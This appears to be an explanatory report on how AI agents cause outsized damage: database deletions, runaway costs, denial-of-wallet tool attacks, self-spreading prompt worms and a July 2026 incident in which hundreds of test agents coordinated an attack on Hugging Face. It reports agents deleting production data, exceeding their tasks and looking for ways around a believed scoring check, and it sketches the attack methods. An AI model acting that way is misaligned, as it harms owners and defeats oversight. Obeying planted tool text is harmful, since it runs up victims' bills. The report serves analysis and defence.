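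The experiment shows that such a failure can happen, but Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate how often. They also describe the case more strongly in their discussion than in their detailed report. In the discussion, they write that the agent "deleted the owner's entire mail server", but in the report, the messages survive at the provider.

### Is the interface to blame, or the agent?

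In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Will Madden (2026) attributes such disasters to failures of tools, not agents. His examples include an agent that responded to a warning about a database's structure by deleting 87 tables, and another that deleted a database and its snapshots. Madden was writing on the blog of Prisma, which makes database tools, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

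The S3 outage supports his view, because a careful organisation with a trained employee and a written procedure had the same kind of accident. So does a 2024 case in which Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion. Copies in other regions did not prevent the loss, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that a backup with another company saved the data. Railway's API would have deleted the PocketOS volume for anyone who sent that token. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software disasters, describes the poorly supervised agent as only one part of the PocketOS story.

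Abdelwahab gives the main reply, that agents use such interfaces differently from people. They work faster and take more turns, and what they do is less closely tied to what somebody asked for. More turns would matter even if an agent were exactly as careful as a person. If each action has a small, independent probability p of being a disastrous mistake, the probability of at least one in N actions is

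P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p were one in 100,000, a figure chosen for illustration, an engineer who runs 5,000 commands a year would have about a 5% chance of a disaster that year. An agent that runs 500,000 would have a chance of more than 99%. On a programmers' forum, a commenter under jeremyccrane's *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below* makes the same point with a version of Murphy's law, saying that any failure will eventually happen unless a strong engineering control prevents it.

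The calculation assumes that p is the same for both, and nobody in this dispute offers figures for it. An agent that copies a server list from a file may make fewer typing mistakes than the S3 employee, but it may also make mistakes that a person rarely would. A PocketOS engineer with a credential problem in staging could have searched unrelated files for a token and deleted a disk, but would have had little reason to. Railway's older automated users were safer in one respect, because a fixed script sends `volumeDelete` only where a programmer has written it. An agent can write that request itself during a task in which nobody had considered deletion.

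The deletion took nine seconds, but Railway would have carried it out just as quickly for a person. An agent's speed matters before the request is sent, because it leaves the owner less time to see where a task is heading.

Madden is therefore right about the size of these accidents, which depends largely on the interface and the credential. He is less convincing about their frequency, because an interface that people and fixed scripts can use for years without a disaster may not stay safe for long when agents use it. Amazon's engineers had routinely removed servers since S3 launched, more than a decade before the 2017 outage. If an agent had run the removal command a hundred times as often, with the same chance of a wrong input each time, Amazon could have expected the outage much sooner.

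## Many calls from one input: loops, retries and fan-out

PocketOS lost its database to a single request, but runaway bills usually come from many requests, most of them cheap and reasonable on their own. The total depends on how many further calls each call triggers and how much text the model rereads along the way.

### When one call leads to another

Fan-out is the number of further calls or agents that one step starts. Suppose each order record in the shop's file lists other orders from the same household, and the refund agent looks those up too. Let m now stand for the average fan-out of a lookup. The first lookup leads to m more on average, those lead to m², and so on, so the expected total is

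N = 1 + m + m² + m³ + …

Multiplying the series by m gives the same series without its first term, so mN = N − 1, and therefore

N = 1 / (1 − m)  when m is below 1

At m = 0.5, the agent makes 2 lookups on average. At 0.9 it makes 10, and at 0.99 it makes 100. When m is 1 or more, the series grows without limit. If every record lists two new orders, the first lookup and the ten generations after it total 2,047 lookups. Such a run eventually ends when the orchestrator cuts it off, the transcript reaches its maximum length, or the agent runs out of orders, which can happen only if it never looks up the same order twice.

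The total rises steeply as m approaches 1, so a small change outside the agent can greatly increase it. If a programmer adds a "similar orders" field to the records and m rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the average run grows from 2 lookups to 20. The research agent that made 500 calls in Forcepoint's demonstration had a fan-out of at least 1 because its poisoned source kept supplying new topics.

Some runs are also much longer than the average. If each call in a loop leads to one more with probability m and otherwise ends the run, the chance of more than k calls is mᵏ. At m = 0.9, the average is 10 calls, but about one run in a hundred goes past 44. In 20 test runs of such an agent, there is roughly a 40% chance that none would go past 30 calls.

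These formulas treat m as constant, but it usually varies. When a tool starts to fail, m can rise for every call at once, and a model may act differently as error messages accumulate. The formulas explain why a run can suddenly become expensive, but they can't predict what a particular run will cost.

### Retries at several layers

A failed call is a common reason for another one. Connections drop now and then, so most software tries a request a few times before giving up. The trouble starts when several layers of software do this independently. Suppose the refund agent tries the refund tool up to three times. On each of those attempts, the tool's code tries the payment company's software library three times, the library tries the payment company three times, and the payment company tries the customer's bank three times. If the bank is down, it receives

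3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

requests for one $60 refund. In general, r attempts at each of k layers make rᵏ requests, so five attempts at each of the four layers would make 625.

On an ordinary day, these retries add little load. If each request to the bank fails independently one time in ten, the bank receives about 1.1 requests per refund. If nine in ten fail, it receives about 10. It receives all 81 only when every request fails, which is when it is least able to handle them. The requests for every other refund in progress multiply in the same way.

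The agent's own layer is less predictable than the other three. Fixed code stops after the third attempt because a programmer set that limit. A model reads the error message and may correct the request, give up or try again with slightly different values. If it tries 20 times, the bank receives 20 × 27 = 540 requests. In the accounting case, one missing value kept an agent retrying.

### Rereading the transcript

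Rereading the transcript each turn further increases the number of tokens an agent reads in a long run. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the n(n + 1)/2 rule means the agent reads 15,000 tokens over 5 turns and 1,275,000 over 50, or 85 times as many.

Prompt caching reduces the cost of this. The provider stores its processing of text that the model has already read, and charges less when the next call begins with exactly the same text. If a cached token costs a fraction c of the ordinary price, the input to n turns that each add t tokens costs as much as

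t × [n + c × n(n − 1)/2]

ordinary tokens. Suppose c is one tenth, a figure chosen for illustration. The 5 turns then cost as much as 6,000 ordinary tokens and the 50 turns as much as 172,500, or about 29 times as much instead of 85. Even if rereading were free, the ratio would be 10, because the longer run still adds ten times as much new text. Caching also depends on the start of the transcript staying the same. An orchestrator that puts the current time at the top of every prompt would lose the discount on everything below it.

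Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, measured the cost, after cache discounts, of keeping old tool replies. They ran agents through two sets of 12 tasks with two model providers. In each session, the orchestrator kept all earlier replies in full, deleted them or replaced them with short summaries. On tasks where the replies contained a lot of unnecessary text, keeping them in full cost 21% to 36% more than either alternative.

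That penalty is much smaller than the quadratic formula might suggest. Cache discounts and limited run lengths probably explain much of the difference, and a session's cost also includes the text that the model writes. But when the orchestrator deleted earlier results from the history, agents succeeded only 2 times out of 12 with each provider on tasks that required those results, compared with 10 and 11 times with summaries.

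### Attacks through a tool

A denial-of-wallet attack runs up its victim's metered charges. Providers limit the length of each reply, which restricts what an attacker can achieve by making a model write one very long reply. But if the limit is M tokens per reply, a run of n turns can produce up to nM tokens.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exploited that difference. Their attacker controls a tool server that an agent already uses, connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. The server offers the same functions and eventually returns the same answer. The attacker changes only the text that describes the tool and reports its progress, so the agent treats a one-step request as a procedure with several steps and writes a lot of filler at each one. A search program tried many small edits to the wording and kept those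 that increased the agent's token use but still let it complete the task.

Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 464 requests from two collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench and BFCL. Each request normally needs only one tool, and a simulator returned prepared tool replies. They measured how many tokens each model wrote. The highest and lowest factors, with two others for comparison, were as follows.

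| Model and task collection | Normal output (tokens) | Output under attack (tokens) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 |
| Seed-32B, BFCL | 950 | 90,298 | 95 |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 |

The factor of 658 comes from the shortest attacked output among the twelve combinations of model and collection. Mistral Large normally wrote only 87 tokens for a BFCL request, so almost any long procedure would have produced a very large factor. If it had normally written 950 tokens, as Seed-32B did, the same attack would have had a factor of 60. Seed-32B wrote the longest attacked output, but its factor was only 95. Across the twelve combinations, the attacked outputs differ by a factor of 1.6 and the normal outputs by a factor of 15, so the ranking mostly reflects how brief each model's normal output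 is.

The experiment's limits also affected the results. Each reply was capped at 16,384 tokens, and a rival attack had six tool calls to match the main attack's budget. Six full replies come to about 98,000 tokens, and the attacked runs averaged between 58% and 92% of that. The amplification factor would be only about six if it were measured in calls.

At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, the attack on Mistral Large raised the cost of a request from less than a tenth of a cent to 57 cents. One such request would do no harm, but a busy service might handle thousands a day. The attack would also slow down other users of the same machine. When Zhou and colleagues ran a harmless job alongside the attacked agents, its speed fell by about half.

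The attack is hard to notice because the user usually still gets a correct answer. Between 76% and 96% of attacked requests produced a long run and still completed the task, compared with ordinary success rates of 84% to 100%. Programs that check an agent's transcript for unsafe behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. *Breaking Agents* (Boyang Zhang, Yicong Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack that drove agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions. According to Zhou and colleagues, that attack often made the task fail, which would have given users a reason to complain.

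The repeated tool calls caused most of the effect, and the automated search for wording caused less of it. Qwen-3-32B normally wrote 638 tokens per ToolBench request. A handwritten version of the attack raised this to 37,425, and the version with the search raised it to 65,273. An older attack that distracts a model with a decoy puzzle in a single turn reached 8,743.

### A truthful tool that never reports completion

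Text can keep an agent in a loop without being false. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that sells subscription software with an agent included. Customers pay a fixed fee, while the company pays for every token the agent uses. The attacker is a customer who adds a status tool to the service and one sentence to an ordinary request.

In the main example, the agent has to create a chat channel for a team and post a message in it. Because of the extra sentence, it must also make sure that a background job that updates the staff directory has finished before stopping. The tool reports the job's status accurately. If no new updates arrive, the job finishes and the agent stops, but if they keep arriving, the job remains unfinished and the agent keeps checking long after it has created the channel.

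With a quiet directory, the agent made 5 calls in each of two runs. With continuous updates, it made 42 in each of two runs, 38 of them status checks. Both long runs ended only because they reached a limit of 40 turns (a turn can include more than one call). In a separate test with a limit of 200, calls on the same task rose from 5 to 200 in all three repetitions. Calls therefore increased by a factor of 8.4 under the first limit and 40 under the second, but neither figure measures how long the agent would have continued without a limit.

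Yu and colleagues also varied the parts of the attack separately on Qwen3.8-27B. When they left out the extra sentence, the agent never used the status tool. When they left out the tool, the agent made 7 calls and stopped. When the updates ended after ten, it made 37 calls and finished normally. The loop therefore needed the sentence, the tool and the unfinished job. A company that reviewed the tool and the request separately could reasonably approve both.

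Some models stopped sooner than others. Under the limit of 200, Anthropic's Sonnet-5 stopped on its own after 26 calls on the channel task. But the same model produced the study's highest factor, nearly 94, on a task in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, where the number of requests to the apps rose from 29 to about 2,700.

That range shows that the highest figure is a poor guide to a typical request. Yu and colleagues selected the tasks, searched for combinations of tool and sentence that produced long runs, and in several cases compared the largest attacked count with the median of the normal runs. This is a fair way to find out what a determined attacker could achieve, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary requests would go wrong. Rossow similarly reported the worst servers separately from the average. The unfinished background job was also simulated, and the attack requires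 a company that lets its customers add their own tools.

In the same experiments, the measured increase in tokens depends heavily on how reread text is counted. In a set of matched runs, the attack raised the total number of tokens by a median factor of 8.7. When Yu and colleagues counted each stretch of the transcript roughly once, as if rereading were free, the factor fell to 1.6. They didn't measure the increase in the actual bill, which would normally fall between the two because cached text is cheaper but seldom free.

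A well-meaning person could write a similar request. An office manager might well ask an agent to confirm that the directory is up to date before finishing, but a large organisation's directory may never be completely up to date. The agent would need a rule for when to stop checking, and neither the request nor the tool provides one.

### Padded replies and the bill for them

Zhang and colleagues studied an attack in which a malicious tool answers each request with a plausible result, a lot of padding and a suggestion that there is more to fetch. The orchestrator keeps each reply in the transcript, so the model processes the padding again on every later turn. They tested six variants, including one that kept its first replies small and enlarged later ones, and another that adjusted the padding according to whether the agent continued. They recorded 243 runs across six model families, including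 some runs without an attack.

Their highest factor was 14,293, but it isn't comparable with Zhou and colleagues' 658. It is all the text the model read during a session divided by the text it read on the first call of that session. A harmless session also scores well above 1. For example, if each of five turns adds as much text as the first, the model reads 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 times its first input. The sessions also began with a message of only 2 to 10 tokens, which kept the denominator small.

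Among sessions for which the provider charged a listed price, the median cost was about 72 cents for the 69 with an attack and 1.4 cents for the nine without one, a factor of about 50. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, 136 times as much as the most expensive normal one, at 2.5 cents. Both comparisons rely on only nine normal sessions, and the listed prices don't include cache discounts.

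Results also varied widely between runs of the same attack. In 11 runs of one variant against Llama 3.3 70B, the standard deviation of the factor was about three times its mean, so a few very long sessions accounted for most of the effect. The simplest variant ended within two turns in all nine attempts against the same model. Ending early protects the model's owner, who cannot rely on it happening.

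Zhang and colleagues also mention Clawdrain, an attack that other researchers carried out on a realistic installation of the OpenClaw agent with a paid model service. Its main form multiplied token use by 6 or 7, far less than the highest results from simulators. One installation isn't enough to tell whether such results are typical, but real tasks usually use more tokens even without an attack, which makes the multiple smaller.

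### Overruns in ordinary use

Agents also run up large bills when nobody is attacking them. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 such overruns from 2023 to April 2026, using GitHub, where users of open-source software report faults publicly. Khan chose 21 projects with at least 1,000 stars (a measure of popularity) that either offered a budget setting or already had a complaint about excessive spending. A search of their fault reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop" produced 167 candidates, of which Khan kept 110. Of those 110, 63 were the overruns, and the other 47 were mostly requests for a spending limit or maintainers' admissions that their project lacked one.

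The catalogue shows that similar overruns have occurred in many projects with different programmers. Because its cases came from a search for "runaway", it can't show what share of agents or runs overrun, and Khan doesn't claim that it does. Reports rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but use of agents also grew over those years, so the increase doesn't show that the risk per run went up.

As a check, Khan chose 20 projects by popularity alone and read 186 of their fault reports. Twelve of the projects had at least one qualifying report. This makes it less likely that the choice of projects created the pattern, although only one person classified these reports, often from the title and first comment. The result also doesn't measure how often failures occur, because a project with one complaint in a million runs counts the same as a project with one in a hundred.

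Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 reports across 12 projects. Poor visibility of costs accounts for 22, and delegation to several sub-agents for 11. This ranking is tentative. Khan and a second person classified the reports independently, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.84 on the type of report, such as a fault or a feature request, but only 0.44 on the cause. Overruns often have several causes, and an unnoticed retry loop could belong in either of the two largest groups.

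The largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150, reported by a single user. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. These amounts depend on who reports losses on GitHub. A developer who loses 50 cents has little reason to write a report, and a bank that loses a large sum is unlikely to describe it publicly. Khan's method also excludes commercial products with private code. The accounting agent's bill was more than 20 times the largest loss in the catalogue.

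Selection also weakens Khan's observation that nobody in any of the cases prevented the overrun before a user had paid for it. When a limit works, there is usually no fault to report, so a catalogue built from complaints would contain few successes even if most overruns stopped early.

### The agent that scanned a hobby network

DN42 is a network whose volunteer members practise the techniques that connect the large networks of the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes how, on 9 May 2026, an account calling itself a friendly AI agent asked the administrators to register it. Its owner wanted an index of the network and had given it a key to Amazon's cloud service that would expire the following week.

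InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent that decided its job required five powerful servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other equipment to share the load. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, duplicating the whole installation. The owner learned of this about a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30. Amazon's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

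Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the work. The original bill was about 1,300 times that amount, and the reduced bill about 380 times. Quite a small number of calls may have been enough, because a rented server continues to cost money after the call that started it has ended. Every repeat of the template added a charge that grew by the hour. The case combines a loop with calls that each had a large effect.

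It is also a poor example of a failure without an attacker, because members of DN42 set out to increase the bill. Lan Tian's account has sections on "gaslighting" the agent, wasting its outgoing traffic, for which Amazon charges, and trying out "tarpits", which are traps that keep a language model busy with worthless material. The agent chose the oversized servers and duplicated them, but nobody has published a breakdown separating the cost of its decisions from the cost of the pranks.

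The evidence for this episode is thin. Kelly, writing for a company that sells spending controls for agents, points out that the story rests on Lan Tian's account and on what the owner reported. Readers must sign in to see the original request, and the email announcing the bill is missing from the public archive. One member suspected a scam from the start because of the talk of a deadline and an Amazon key. The story spread widely because it is funny and the sum is large. Agents that wasted $40 on a similar job would have attracted no attention, so the case cannot show what such a job usually costs.

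### Ratios without bills, and bills without ratios

The laboratory studies include a normal run for comparison, so they can give an amplification factor, but the money involved is small. The records of real overruns often give a sum in dollars but seldom include what the task should have cost. In the accounting case, for example, nobody has published the normal number of calls for a reconciliation. A factor of 658 and a bill of $6,531 could both describe serious problems, but neither figure can be used in place of the other.

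An attacker who used padded replies would need more than 1,900 sessions to match the DN42 bill, even at $3.40 each, the highest session cost that Zhang and colleagues recorded. At their median of 72 cents, the attacker would need about 9,100. A popular tool might reach that many sessions in a day, but a tool with a handful of users might never do so.

An attacker with a company's credentials can send paid requests directly, which is quicker than tricking an agent into a loop. InfoQ reports that thieves took the access keys of a three-person agency and used them to run expensive language models on its account. The agency normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month, and the thieves ran up $14,000 in a day.

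## How an error or instruction spreads between agents

In most of the cases so far, one agent did all the damage. When agents exchange messages or share files, one agent's mistake can change what other agents do. An error or instruction spreads when one agent acts on it and produces output that leads another agent to act on it too. The output may be a message, a note in shared memory or a file that the second agent opens days later.

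### The condition for growth

Suppose an affected agent reaches k other agents, and each of them acts on what it receives with probability q. The first agent then affects

g = k × q

others on average. If g is above 1, the number of affected agents tends to grow from one round to the next. If g is below 1, the error dies out, although it may reach a few agents first. The arithmetic is the same as for calls that trigger further calls, except that a team has a limited number of agents, so growth slows as fewer unaffected ones remain.

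Suppose the shop replaces its refund agent with ten, each responsible for 1,000 of the 10,000 orders. A supplier recalls one faulty lamp. One agent misreads the notice as a recall of every product, refunds all its orders and tells the other nine to do the same. Each recipient has a one-in-three chance of acting on the message, which means refunding its own 1,000 orders and sending the message to all the other agents.

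Here g is 9 × 1/3, or 3. On average, the error affects 9.4 of the ten agents, including the first, and the shop loses about $566,000. The chance that the error stays with the first agent is less than 3%.

Suppose the shop routes every message through a checking agent, which compares any claimed recall with the supplier's notice and stops 80% of the false ones. The chance that a message gets through and convinces its recipient falls to 1/15, and g falls to 0.6. The error now affects about two agents on average, for a loss of about $123,000, and in 54% of cases it never leaves the first agent. The check prevents almost 88% of the further losses, more than the 80% of false messages it stops, because an agent that never receives the error can't pass it on.

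A checking agent in the middle also creates a new danger. If it misreads the notice and the other agents treat its messages as orders, the shop could lose the whole $600,000 at once. The 80% figure may also be too high for a planted instruction, because an attacker can try different wordings until one gets through.

### Errors that add up without spreading

A larger team can fail more often even if its agents never communicate. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a theorem about n agents that work on separate subtasks, where the combined result fails if any error survives. If each agent errs independently with probability p, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n × p. The same formula gives one agent's chance of a disaster over many commands. If ten agents each fail 2% of the time, the team fails 18.3% of the time, about 9 times the rate for one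 agent. If a central agent catches a share d of the errors, p(1 − d) replaces p in the formula. At d = 80%, the team fails 3.9% of the time, about twice as often as one agent. The central agent would have to catch about 90% of errors to bring the team back to 2%.

This comparison favours the single agent, because that agent does only a tenth of the work. One agent that carried out all ten subtasks in turn, with the same 2% risk on each, would also fail 18.3% of the time. The higher failure rate comes from the amount of work, not from errors passing between agents.

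### What the scaling study measured

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with several team designs, most with three or four agents. They tested 260 combinations of model, design and task collection, giving each design the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. Their best-known finding is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times.

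The table gives the reported results, with a comparison of failure rates calculated from the success rates.

| Design | Who exchanges messages | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to one agent | Reported error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Nobody; a final step combines the answers | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
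| Centralised | Each agent with a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | Each agent with a coordinator and some peers | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues now describe the factor of 17.2 for independent teams as a trace-level factor, an estimate from the text of the agents' transcripts of how far coordination failures compound during a run. The first version of their study defined it as a ratio of failure rates, but independent teams could not have failed 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have a ratio of only 1.9. The study uses one value per design for all the task collections, and in its statistical model the factor by itself had no significant effect on success.

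The factor of 17.2 reflects errors that nobody caught before the final step combined the answers. It doesn't measure spread between agents either, because the independent agents exchanged no messages. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites both factors in support of its theorem, but under that theorem the factor for a team of four can be at most 4, so the factors in the two works must measure different things.

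The same study has good evidence that agents can catch each other's errors. In the three designs where agents communicated, factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% compared with a single agent. The reduction reached 31.4% in financial analysis, where figures are relatively easy to verify. In independent teams, factual errors rose by 4.6%. A coordinator was especially good at noticing missing context, which affected 15.8% to 25.2% of baseline runs but only 8.3% of centralised ones.

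More communication did not always help. In the hybrid design, numerical errors rose to 26.4%, above the baseline range of 20.9% to 24.1%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors passed from agent to agent. Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents affected 12.4% of hybrid runs but 1.8% of centralised runs. These results are the study's closest measure of harmful spread.

Checking also takes effort. A centralised team needed 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for one agent, and completed about the same share of tasks overall, but results varied widely by task. Centralised teams scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can research separate questions in parallel. In the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the previous one, every team design scored between 39% and 70% lower than a single agent.

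### Instructions that copy themselves

Accidental errors spread only if agents happen to repeat them, but an attacker can write an instruction that tells the model to pass it on. In early demonstrations from 2024, *Agent Smith* used an image passed between simulated agents in conversation, and *Prompt Infection* used text. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), *Prompt Infection* showed that malicious instructions can pass directly from model to model, and an earlier project, Morris II, showed that a self-copying prompt can spread through applications built on language models.

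Experiments in 2026 turned to agents that have more tools and keep files between sessions. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack in which a message gets an agent to save a standing instruction in a file that its software loads at the start of every session. The model treats the file's contents as authoritative and doesn't recheck whether they are legitimate. The saved instruction then makes the agent attach the whole text to its messages in shared channels, where other agents read it. The attacker can later change what the affected agents do by editing online material they fetch, without infecting them again.

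Both steps raise g. An instruction that lasts one session reaches only the agents contacted in that session, but a saved one can reach new agents every day until somebody removes it. The affected agent also keeps talking to a reluctant recipient for several turns. If each turn had an illustrative, independent 10% chance of success, the chance of success within five turns would be 41%.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* extends the attack to several different agent products, where it spreads without any action by a person. The paper also reports that reading can be more dangerous than writing for these systems, which reverses a common assumption in computer security. Most software only displays a hostile text file, but an agent may follow the instructions in it. A read-only credential would therefore limit the damage an agent could do to the files it reads, but would not stop it from picking up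 the instructions.

These experiments show that such attacks are possible. Whether one would grow in a particular company depends on how many other agents each agent contacts and how many of those comply. A worm that weakened at each step, as the planted instructions did in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, might never reach a g of 1.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two main accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two investigators and a contractor to work at OpenAI for six days. They examined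 about 1,300 transcripts and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents communicated through a message board that they improvised in a shared store of software packages. The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

It would be easy to conclude that one request for help led to an attack by 700 agents. Neither account traces the incident to so small a cause, and both contain evidence against it:

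- Agents had started another board about five hours earlier, and the agent that began the main board did not know about it.
- Agents in training runs had been leaving notes for each other in the same kind of store since May.
- OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, which erased the earlier messages. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day.
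- An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way, so many agents had the same reason to look for help or for a way to cheat.

Nobody can rerun the week without that first message, so its amplification factor is unknown. The other board suggests that the agents would probably have found each other anyway. The number of participants also rose partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

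The attack itself provides much better evidence of spread. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face. Another reproduced the method and posted it, and a third dropped its own project and alerted the rest. The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. METR found that over 90% of 533 agents that had already been using the board for at least four hours joined. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but joined because they thought the results would help the group.

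An error or instruction spreads much more easily on a message board than through private messages, because every reader can see every post. With 533 agents on a board, k is 532, so g exceeds 1 if each affected agent persuades, on average, just over one of its 532 readers. The agents also posted tools and results, so a new agent could use discoveries it might never have made alone.

Participation fell sharply on 12 July. A large share of the agents stopped at about the same time, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, so the drop doesn't show that the spread was ending on its own.

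METR's account has limits too. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with METR and could remove confidential details. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR notes otherwise. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse most of it. These agents often made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing.

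### The same mistake without contact

Several agents can make the same mistake without communicating if it has a common cause, such as a misleading document, a faulty tool or a weakness in the model they share. About 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on one internal OpenAI model, and they sometimes came up with the same idea separately. For example, two agents set up personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, and METR believes the second had not seen the first. Later agents clearly copied the idea, so the habit had a common cause but also spread from agent to agent.

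Common causes hardly change the average number of errors, but they make errors coincide. Suppose each of the ten refund agents has a 2% chance of misreading a recall notice. On average, 0.2 agents misread each notice, whether or not their errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten agree on a wrong reading is negligible. If they all misread exactly the same notices, the chance is 2%, and each such notice costs the shop $600,000.

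Errors shared by copies of a model also weaken a majority vote among them. If three agents each misread 10% of notices independently, the majority gets 2.8% wrong. If half of each agent's errors instead come from wording that misleads every copy, the majority gets 5.8% wrong, and adding more copies could not bring the figure below 5%. A checking agent that runs on the same model can be misled by the same wording. METR's own analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR says it could not rule out that its analysis agents had misled it.

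The false belief behind much of the incident involved both mechanisms. The agents had read a research paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject answers obtained by unintended means. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The paper was a common cause, and newcomers picked up the conclusion from the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the expected answers and could have scored perfectly by submitting them. Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways around the supposed check, and the attack grew out of that search. The belief remained uncorrected through more than 70,000 messages and files, perhaps because an agent could test it only by submitting an answer, and normally stopped running once it did.

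Spread between agents and errors with a common cause need different remedies. To stop spread, an owner can check or delay messages, reduce the number of agents each one can reach, and delete saved instructions from affected agents. None of this helps if ten agents each misread the same notice. For a common cause, the owner can correct the notice, repair the shared tool, or use a check that doesn't depend on the same model, such as a line of code that compares product numbers with the supplier's list. Correcting the notice does little for an agent that has already saved a false conclusion.

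One way to tell a spreading error from one with a common cause is to give the same input to several agents that cannot communicate. If most of them still make the mistake, a common cause is enough to explain it. The order of events also helps, since a spreading error should appear in one agent's output before other agents act on it. A shop that doesn't yet know which problem it has can limit the damage from either by giving a new notice to one agent first and waiting before giving it to the rest.

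In early July, OpenAI replaced the store, which removed the messages. It also withdrew a shared credential and blocked some of the routes that agents had used. But the impossible tasks remained, and the agents could all still reach a single store. OpenAI had also trained the internal model while the earlier boards existed. If the model learned in training to look for other agents, which neither account establishes, deleting old messages could not remove the habit.

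### Whether more agents mean more risk

Adding agents to a team without adding checks increases risk. Each new agent adds chances for an error to occur and, if every agent can write to every other, also increases k. At a one-in-three chance of acceptance, g is 1 for a team of four and 3 for a team of ten. METR also judges that the agents on the board reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

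Kim and colleagues found that a team can also make fewer factual errors than one agent, so the number of agents is a poor measure of risk by itself. In their best designs, each answer could be challenged before the team used it. On the Hugging Face board, agents challenged one another, and some developed rules for pausing or vetoing a plan. In one case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead, too little time for the others to respond.

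Using different models might make agents less likely to make the same errors, but it can also make a team worse at its task. In a small test of 13 mixed teams on web research, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised teams scored 2 points higher. The test measured success, not whether the mixed teams shared fewer mistakes.

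The study's tasks also had a right answer and no money at stake, so its error rates are little help in estimating the size of a loss. The shop's loss depends on what each agent can refund. If each of the ten agents has a credential that covers only its own 1,000 orders, one mistaken agent can lose at most $60,000 unless it persuades others. If all ten hold the shop's original credential, any one can lose the full $600,000 without sending a message.

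## Limits on the size of a single action

A credential that covers 1,000 orders still lets one call refund all of them. A per-action cap limits the call itself. It is a maximum size for a single tool call, in money, rows, recipients or another unit. If v(a) is the size of action a and c is the cap, the orchestrator lets the action run only when

v(a) ≤ c

With a cap of $150, the refund agent could pay $60 for order 4127. A call to refund all 10,000 orders would total $600,000, so the cap would block it.

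A model will sometimes choose a wrong action, and a cap limits the loss from each one. The orchestrator receives every action before it runs, so it can measure the action's size and stop any that exceeds the cap, without knowing why the model chose it. For example, a cap on refunds stops an oversized refund whether it came from a blank order number or a planted instruction.

### Where the argument is weak

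Incidents such as the one at PocketOS leave little doubt that models choose wrong actions, but a cap helps only with errors larger than the cap. If the refund agent usually errs by refunding the wrong $60 order, a $150 cap will not prevent that mistake.

A confidence check can't replace a cap on the size of an action. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, point out that an agent can be confident and wrong, for instance when it reads an ambiguous request as permission for something the customer didn't intend. A confidence check would let that action through, whatever its size.

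An action's size is easy to measure when the call includes the amount, but the units can still cause errors. Payment software often takes amounts in cents, so a $60 refund appears as 6000. If a programmer writes a $150 cap as 15000 and the refund tool works in dollars, the agent can refund $15,000.

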